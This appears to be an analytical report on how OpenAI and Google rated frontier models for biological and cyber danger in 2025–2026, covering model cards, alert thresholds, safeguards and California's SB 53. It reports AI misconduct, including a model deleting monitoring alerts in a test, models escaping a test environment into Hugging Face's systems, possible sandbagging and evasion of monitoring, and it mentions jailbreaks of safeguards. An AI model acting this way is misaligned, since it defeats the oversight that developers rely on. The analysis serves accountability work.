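Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the rating on social media against people who thought the danger imaginary. In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that Barak conceded models might have offered nothing beyond a web search in 2024 but said this was "definitely not true today". He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Without safeguards, ChatGPT Agent could narrow the knowledge gap.

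Barak also said that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". The seven experts' ratings support his argument about knowledge, because they placed the model's answers close to those of a specialist. His statement that "the risk is very real" goes further than the system card, because OpenAI had not measured what novices could do with the unrestricted model. The news coverage conveyed only part of this uncertainty. Nolan wrote that the rating meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, and reported OpenAI's doubts later in the article.

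The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological dangers, gave a favourable assessment in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Its consultant Teran praised OpenAI for acting without waiting for definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card and bringing in outside testers. Teran also asked how well the protections would withstand jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it could detect and stop an attacker. Teran relied on OpenAI's own account and did not test the system, so the praise was for the company's approach.

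OpenAI has since acted on the plan for vetted access. It built GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences, and made it available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", according to its *GPT-5 System Card*. It also reused the sentence about having no definitive evidence. That sentence was still on OpenAI's GPT-5 page when ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company pages, recorded a later edit.

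OpenAI soon gave the finding less space in its system cards. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the safety measures as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The full card covers biology in about three pages, with four question-based tests, whereas OpenAI had listed seven kinds of evidence for ChatGPT Agent, including the work of outside evaluators.

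According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three models in the family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The first of the six points OpenAI considered most important in the card was about cybersecurity. When OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August, it kept the same ratings and safeguards.

OpenAI's wording had become firmer by November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card as saying that OpenAI had "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold for biology. This is a claim about what the models can do, whereas in July 2025 OpenAI had only chosen to treat ChatGPT Agent as High. None of the seven headline points that Mowshowitz goes through gives the biology rating, though they include the models' hacking skills, GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for AI self-improvement,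 and its ability to evade monitoring.

New results from GPT-6.2 do not explain the firmer wording. Mowshowitz notes that it scored slightly lower than the previous model on the tests for High. An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), also found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability. The evidence is much stronger than it was in 2025, though. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%, and it far exceeded the median expert across SecureBio's knowledge tests. It also matched or came close to published results when asked to rebuild biological AI tools from scientific papers. These tests still measure answers and computer work, and SecureBio's assessment did not include a trial of novices, so the central question from 2025 remains hard to answer directly.

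OpenAI now rates its main models High for biology by default. It gives the rating to both small and large models, and a new model no longer has to improve on earlier ones in biology to receive it. This is a reasonable precaution, since a model roughly as capable as one already rated High should have the same protections. But outsiders can now learn almost nothing from the rating about how one OpenAI model differs from the next.

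Safeguards still need to be checked for each new model. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer monitors switched off and asked it for help evading DNA suppliers' screening. The model refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had blocked all the requests, but SecureBio pointed out that a jailbreak could bypass the monitors and that OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers.

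### What would count as Critical

As biology testing for High has become routine, OpenAI has put more effort into Critical, the level above it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the High and Critical tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that biology takes up pages 7 to 22 of the card.

A model reaches Critical in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it could carry out the whole process of engineering or synthesising a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI prescribes a halt in development for Critical models.

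The published evidence on new threats suggests that OpenAI's models fall short of the Critical threshold. In 2025, experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor, found that ChatGPT Agent could summarise published work but did not significantly help them design new, workable threats. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge, using short, open-ended prompts to try to draw dangerous ideas from an unrestricted version. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios, as quoted by Turner. The Critical threshold, however, concerns help for an expert.

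OpenAI has a test of how well a model does laboratory work unaided, but wrote that it did not yet have an indicative threshold for a worrying result. In the test, run by a company called Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of simulated work, which included modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms, operating instruments and recovering from mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. Other new tests are also exploratory, including one in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments.

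A Critical rating would therefore depend heavily on judgement. It might follow if experts obtained a credible design for a new threat, or if a model completed a realistic laboratory process on its own. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved the rating but was not confident, partly because they might have been sandbagging. The definition may also change. In August 2026, after deciding that Astra might have reached Critical for cyberattacks, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

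## Google's alerts, from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's first warnings were about models that were getting close to a dangerous capability level. Google marks this stage with an alert threshold just below each critical capability level (CCL). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a formal marker for it.

If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the CCL, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL a "safety buffer". The buffer works only if models improve by less than this gap from one round of tests to the next.

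Google responds to an alert with a response plan. If a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL), Google also needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For weapons and cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires a safety case only before external release, not for further development or use inside the company.

Google can base an alert on expert opinion as well as test scores, so outsiders cannot always check one against a published number.

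### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach an alert threshold, the one for the cyberattack critical capability level (CCL). At the time, Google defined this CCL as significant help with high-impact attacks, cutting the attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more.

Google released the model before publishing its model card. On 9 April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the card was still missing, in apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and international bodies. A spokesperson had said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

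In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, published on 16 April 2025, Google DeepMind promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When it updated the card on 9 May, it left that promise out of the introduction and mentioned only a technical report, due after the 2.5 series became generally available.

Google's published tests were also less detailed than Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) rates the detail on biological and chemical weapons as moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and high for Claude Opus 4.

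### Deep Think and the first weapons alert

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, was the first to reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google ran its full set of tests because the model differed so much from earlier ones. The results are in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025).

A model reached the CCL in question, CBRN Uplift Level 1, if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and thereby substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event, compared with using no generative AI. Google wrote "More evaluation needed" in the column recording whether Deep Think had reached this level.

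Google based the alert mainly on expert red-teaming. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios covering everything a poorly resourced attacker would need to do. Google then asked them how much more likely the model made a successful attack and how much time it saved. The experts disagreed about the attacker's chances without the model, but thought the model provided substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google did not publish their estimates.

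The other evidence was mixed. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, but Google considers the knowledge they test necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Its answers to open questions were often more detailed than earlier models' answers, but they did not consistently get past all the most difficult steps. Outside testers found errors that only an expert would notice, which limits the danger from novices in particular because they would be the least able to correct the model.

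This was weaker evidence than Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4, because Google's tests included no controlled comparison of people planning an attack with and without the model. The impressions of fifteen experts justified caution but could not establish whether the model had reached the CCL.

Google responded much as it would have if the model had reached the CCL. It wrote an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. It added measures to stop dangerous answers, limited how much people could use the model, and had automated systems flag suspicious conversations for human reviewers, including weapons experts. Because this monitoring happens after the model answers, it can be more thorough than a live filter but cannot block the answer. Google gave no failure rates for any of these safeguards, whereas OpenAI had published several for ChatGPT Agent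 two weeks earlier.

Deep Think also stayed above the cyber alert threshold. On Google's suite of simulated break-ins, it solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, 13 of 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. Google set the easy challenges at a college student's level and the hard ones at an experienced professional's. Google concluded that the model was below the CCL because it struggled with the challenges most like real attacks.

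The suite alone could not support that conclusion, because a model might help a human attacker with stages the suite leaves out. Google therefore used a second test of 48 challenges covering skills such as reconnaissance and staying hidden. Deep Think solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

These counts depend on how many attempts the model gets, because Google counts a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Google allowed Deep Think 50 attempts at the hard challenges in the second test. Allowing many attempts is a sensible way to look for danger, because attackers can also try again, but scores are comparable only if the number of attempts is similar.

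### One alert withdrawn, the other kept

Google answered the open question about Deep Think three and a half months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met", but Google did not describe the analysis alongside this finding or explain why its assessment had changed. Anthropic appears never to have published a conclusion on the same question about Claude Opus 4.

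Google also placed Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and generally stronger model, below the alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed. In September 2025, Google had redefined the CCL so that a model reached it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gave people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google argued that the new definition was better calibrated to real-world harm than a test of capability in isolation.

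The change makes it hard to tell how much of the lower rating came from the model and how much from the definition. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test. But red-teamers found that it gave minimal uplift over the web, mostly by saving time, while Deep Think had given substantial uplift in some areas. Outside testers thought it could save trained users time but helped less trained users little and sometimes made them do worse. The new definition was also stricter in one respect, because it included attackers with medium resources.

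Google also had better evidence by then. In a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, novices attempted physical laboratory work with either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. Google counted the preliminary results among its reasons for thinking that Gemini 3 Pro would not provide dangerous uplift, though the trial had tested an older model.

The cyber alert remained in force. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard skills challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found unintended shortcuts in two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both properly. Google had expected this test to become too easy and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a full, multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that it was below the CCL.

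Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same ratings in February 2026, although it had improved in both areas. Google had called Gemini 3 Pro's answers about weapons "occasionally actionable". It called the new model's answers "highly accurate and actionable", but thought they still lacked enough novelty and detail at critical stages. SecureBio, which also tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model it had evaluated to outscore every expert who took its virology test. This is consistent with Google's rating, since answering hard questions is only part of building a weapon. But a model below Google's alert threshold could already answer virology questions better than most specialists.

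### Tracked capability levels

In April 2026, Google added tracked capability levels (TCLs) for dangers that are "significant" but less than severe. A model reaches the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) level if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of such an attack. A second level covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. There is no tracked level for cyberattacks.

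A tracked level describes its own harm, while an alert threshold only shows how far a model is from a CCL. A model that reaches a tracked level needs safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and internal approval before release, but does not need a safety case.

According to a published critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework does not explain how to tell significant harm from severe harm in practice, and its definition of the second tracked level is vague. The first objection is important because the two CBRN levels differ only in whether the harm is significant or severe.

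Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model that Google documented in August 2026, shows that the levels are hard to put in order. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL. Yet Google ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the tracked level, which is supposedly lower. If the alert threshold is only marginally below the CCL, a model that reaches it should already have passed a level defined by lesser harm. The two levels may involve different scenarios, but the card does not explain the result. On this evidence, outsiders cannot rely on the tracked level to provide an earlier warning than the alert.

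The red-teaming results behind the alert were more worrying than anything Google had reported for Gemini 3 Pro. Some experts got accurate, usable information from the model across the whole process in both scenarios they tested. Google still placed the model below the CCL because the average scores were modest and experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

The alert may have come late, because Google had not fully assessed the two preceding Flash models. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), it relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning that neither model had meaningful new abilities in the dangerous areas. It ran extra tests only for cyberattacks, where earlier models had already reached the alert threshold.

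Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash 23 days after Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model it was based on. It scored 82.1% on a benchmark of real biology research tasks, up from 76.1%. Because the gain was only six points, Gemini 3.6 Flash may already have been near or above the alert threshold, but only the red-teaming that Google saved for 3.7 Flash could have shown this. Google had at least strengthened the weapons and cyber safeguards on 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, which covers the next model in the series, again refers to an earlier assessment, this time the one for 3.7 Flash.

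### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next main model on 30 September 2026. It described Argon as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Google published the model card and a safety report of more than 90 pages on 13 October.

Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs for biological weapons and cyberattacks. It had said the same about Deep Think and the weapons CCL, but had placed all earlier Gemini models below the cyber CCL.

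Argon completed all 12 simulated attacks in the cyber tests, up from five for the previous generation. Less than a year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had completed none of the 13 multi-stage attacks in what was then Google's newest test. The sets differ in size, so the results may not be directly comparable, but performance has clearly improved.

A perfect score also cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. Google's medium challenges had already reached this limit with Deep Think, and nearly all its hard ones had with Gemini 3 Pro. Still, 12 out of 12 does not establish that Argon is at the CCL, because Google now defines that level by the additional harm to expect from real attacks. A simulation can only help estimate that harm, which depends partly on who would use the model and how much it would save them.

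Google released Argon on the basis of safety cases, as its framework requires for a model at a CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes tests of how much dangerous material the misuse safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. The company also has a trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program. Google depends much more on the safety cases for Argon than it did on the earlier argument for Deep Think, whose abilities were in greater doubt. If Argon's safeguards fail, Google can no longer argue that the model is probably too weak to help with a severe attack.

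The CBRN assessment also covers whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Google had reason to check because Gemini 3.7 Flash could already tell when it was in a testing environment, although it could not get around the restrictions there.

Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, but wrote that some components "are getting automated" while humans remain involved. Its models had been improving on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human-written solution. Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27, all below the alert threshold. A threshold above the human solution is defensible because Google considers these short, self-contained tasks easier than ordinary research. Google can also consider how much its own work has sped up, which outsiders cannot observe.

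### Alerts inside long documents

Google has usually published these findings where only a careful reader would notice them. In the 20-page Deep Think card, Google states on page 19, in a section on safeguards, that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the CCL. The results table on page 8 contains the milder phrase about further evaluation.

The alert for Gemini 3.7 Flash is even easier to miss. Google introduced the results by saying that the model had not reached any tracked or critical level, and the final column of the table reads "CCL not reached". The alert is in the middle of a table cell, in a sentence about red-teaming.

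Journalists who do find an alert may misread it. Covering the Deep Think card, The Decoder reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas". It took the alert to mean that the model could significantly aid poorly resourced attackers, which is close to the definition of the CCL. Google had not concluded that the model had reached the CCL, and a short public statement explaining the difference between an alert and a CCL might have prevented the confusion.

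With Argon, Google did publish a separate article, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Its title and subtitle refer to Google's approach to safety without indicating that the model might have reached two CCLs. OpenAI, by contrast, had announced separately in August that its model Astra might have reached Critical for cyberattacks.

The tables do have an advantage over announcements. They cover the same areas each time, including those where Google found no cause for concern, so a reader can see when a rating changes from one model to the next. A company that announces only its most alarming findings leaves no such record. But Google could do both, and readers can't use a table until it is published. On 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's own index, still had no entry for two later Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon.

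### How much notice the alerts gave

| Model | Document | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April–June 2025 | Below alert | Alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert; CCL undecided, later ruled out | Alert |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below alert, under a new definition | Alert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Below alert | Alert |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Alert | Alert |
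| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | CCL not ruled out | CCL not ruled out |

Google issued its alert for cyberattacks more than a year before it could no longer rule out the CCL. That is long enough for software companies or governments to prepare, but the alert gave them very little indication of when the danger would arrive, because it was the same for a model that solved half of the hard skills challenges and for one that solved nearly all of them. The scores would have been a better guide to the timing, especially the rise from 6 to 11 out of 12 in November 2025.

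The warnings about weapons were less consistent. The buffer gave no advance notice with Deep Think, the first model to reach the alert threshold, because Google could not show that it was below the CCL. Google then withdrew that concern, and its next two main models were below the alert threshold. A model reached the threshold again in August 2026, two months before the finding on Argon. To anticipate that finding, an outsider would have had to notice the alert in the card for a cheaper model and guess that Google's next large model would go further.

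Google benefited more from the alert system than outsiders did. Because of the alerts, Google added safeguards to Deep Think before it had determined whether the model had reached a CCL, and kept testing later models for hacking ability even when it skipped other assessments. By the time it could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs, it had been running safeguards in both areas for over a year. An alert would be more useful to outsiders if Google announced it when it happened and gave its own estimate of how soon a model might reach the CCL.

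## GPT-5.3-Codex: a cybersecurity rating becomes a legal question

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and running software. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, had taken effect five weeks earlier. Within days of the release, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, because the High rating seemed to require safeguards that the company had not applied.

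### Why OpenAI rated the model High

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that the model was below High in cybersecurity, but that the company expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It then publicly warned that upcoming models might reach High. Scores on its capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

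A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI chose one test for each skill and set a threshold for each test.

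GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because its simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. OpenAI therefore wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could not rule it out.

The model improved most on the simulated networks. It solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if a model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running modified software, find a copy of that software, work out its flaw and take control of the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another, the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring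 system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI closed this unintended route, the model failed the scenario.

Scores on the other two tests barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, up from 87%. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency, and had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the three-point gap is about three attempts out of 102. The card does not give the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rating depended on this small difference.

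Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release, saw less progress. Its *Model Evaluation* called GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios because it failed to reason coherently from one stage to the next or to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. By contrast, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, observed the model making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours and used it to find new bugs in real software.

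This evidence supports a precautionary rating but not a firm finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

### Safeguards against outside attackers

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a two-stage monitor like the one on ChatGPT Agent. Any logged-in user could use the model's hacking abilities by default, but people who often made risky requests had to verify their identity to keep that access. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second stage of the monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous answers.

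Red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks of that second stage in 1,375 hours, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the six, given its other layers of protection, and said it would fix them. The Midas Project's complaint was about a different danger, a model that acts against OpenAI from inside the company.

### The clause in dispute

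A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the risk and the required safeguards for each threshold. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it requires protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. These protections guard against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project argued OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before deploying GPT-5.3-Codex.

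OpenAI replied that the clause applies only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction. It had already given this reading in a note in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" the clause's wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions. The company told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed.

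The framework gives this reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the same row of the table, in the description of the risk that an autonomous model with strong hacking skills could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. The misalignment safeguards make most sense as a response to that risk.

But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. On this reading, the company could have relied on the model's limited autonomy, but only as an argument in a safeguards report, not as an exemption. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its internal monitoring, which reviews activity only after the fact, was not adequate for such a report.

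OpenAI also had little evidence that the model lacked autonomy. It said it had no robust tests or thresholds for autonomy and relied on proxies. It applied safeguards because it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, yet treated its uncertainty about autonomy as a reason not to apply them. The two abilities overlap. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy gives a cyberattack as its example, and the company had just said it could not rule out that the model could automate attacks from start to finish.

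Outside evidence on autonomy was mixed. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex an average of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. But Apollo found that the model rarely deceived anyone, and Irregular's results suggest it handled long operations poorly.

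The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the text, although the wording is loose enough for OpenAI to defend its narrower one. The timing also counts against OpenAI, which published that reading on the day it had to rely on it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the company could have updated its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it. He added that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

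### No official finding

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue under the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, he said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). No official decision on the complaint appears to have been made public since.

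The dispute revived in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, according to Mission Local, but it is separate from the February complaint.

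For its later model Astra, OpenAI adopted protections of the kind at issue. It began monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each framework must describe how the company defines and assesses capability thresholds, but the company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards.

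When the company releases a new model above that computing threshold, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading could therefore excuse its claim that it complied, but not necessarily the missing safeguards.

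In July, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, which is only partly right. OpenAI chose what to put in it, but if this is the framework the company publishes under SB 53, the law requires OpenAI to follow it.

The law covers a narrower set of dangers than OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a hacker who closely directs a model may fall outside this definition, but a misaligned model escaping OpenAI's control fits it well. The disputed clause is therefore closer to what the law covers than most of OpenAI's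 protections against hackers are.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest companies must send the office a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

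The reporting duty has large gaps. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, except in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported.

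### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after lawmakers brought it closer to SB 53. It will require the largest developers to implement, publish and follow safety frameworks and to report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. This could affect declarations, because the office might specify what companies must disclose without waiting for a new law.

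Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But the future of state laws is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would instead turn the California and New York approach into federal law, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

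The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has "systemic risk". Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission.

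The requirement for a document like the Preparedness Framework comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, not from the Act itself. The code was published in July 2025, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. Signatories commit to writing and following a safety framework and to giving the AI Office a report on each covered model. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

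| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 | July 2025, for companies that sign |
| Safety framework | Must write and publish | Must write and publish | Must assess and reduce risks; no framework specified | Must write and give to the AI Office |
| Adherence to it | Required | Required | Not applicable | Required of signatories |
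| Test results | Public summary at release | Public risk documents and filed disclosures | Records for the AI Office | Report to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Notice to an authority | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risks | Safety incidents | Models above the computing level; serious incidents | Model reports; serious incidents |

### Which declarations the law required

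Every public declaration in 2025 was legally voluntary. Anthropic's statement on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's on ChatGPT Agent and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all came before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect, Google's by one day. The declarations on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came later, but the rules generally required developers to inform regulators, not the public.

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required the three companies to publish the results of their threshold assessments when they release a model above the computing level. The law covers GPT-5.3-Codex, and later releases such as Gemini 4 Argon, if their training used enough computing power. OpenAI did not give the computing figure for GPT-5.3-Codex in the system card, but it did not tell Fortune that the model was exempt. Smaller models, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, are more likely to be exempt.

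The duty applies at release and does not require a separate announcement. OpenAI had apparently not yet released Astra when it said in August 2026 that the model might be Critical, so that statement was probably voluntary. However, the ban on misleading statements also covers voluntary announcements, and a company could break it by exaggerating a danger as well as by hiding one.

### How legal duties change what companies declare

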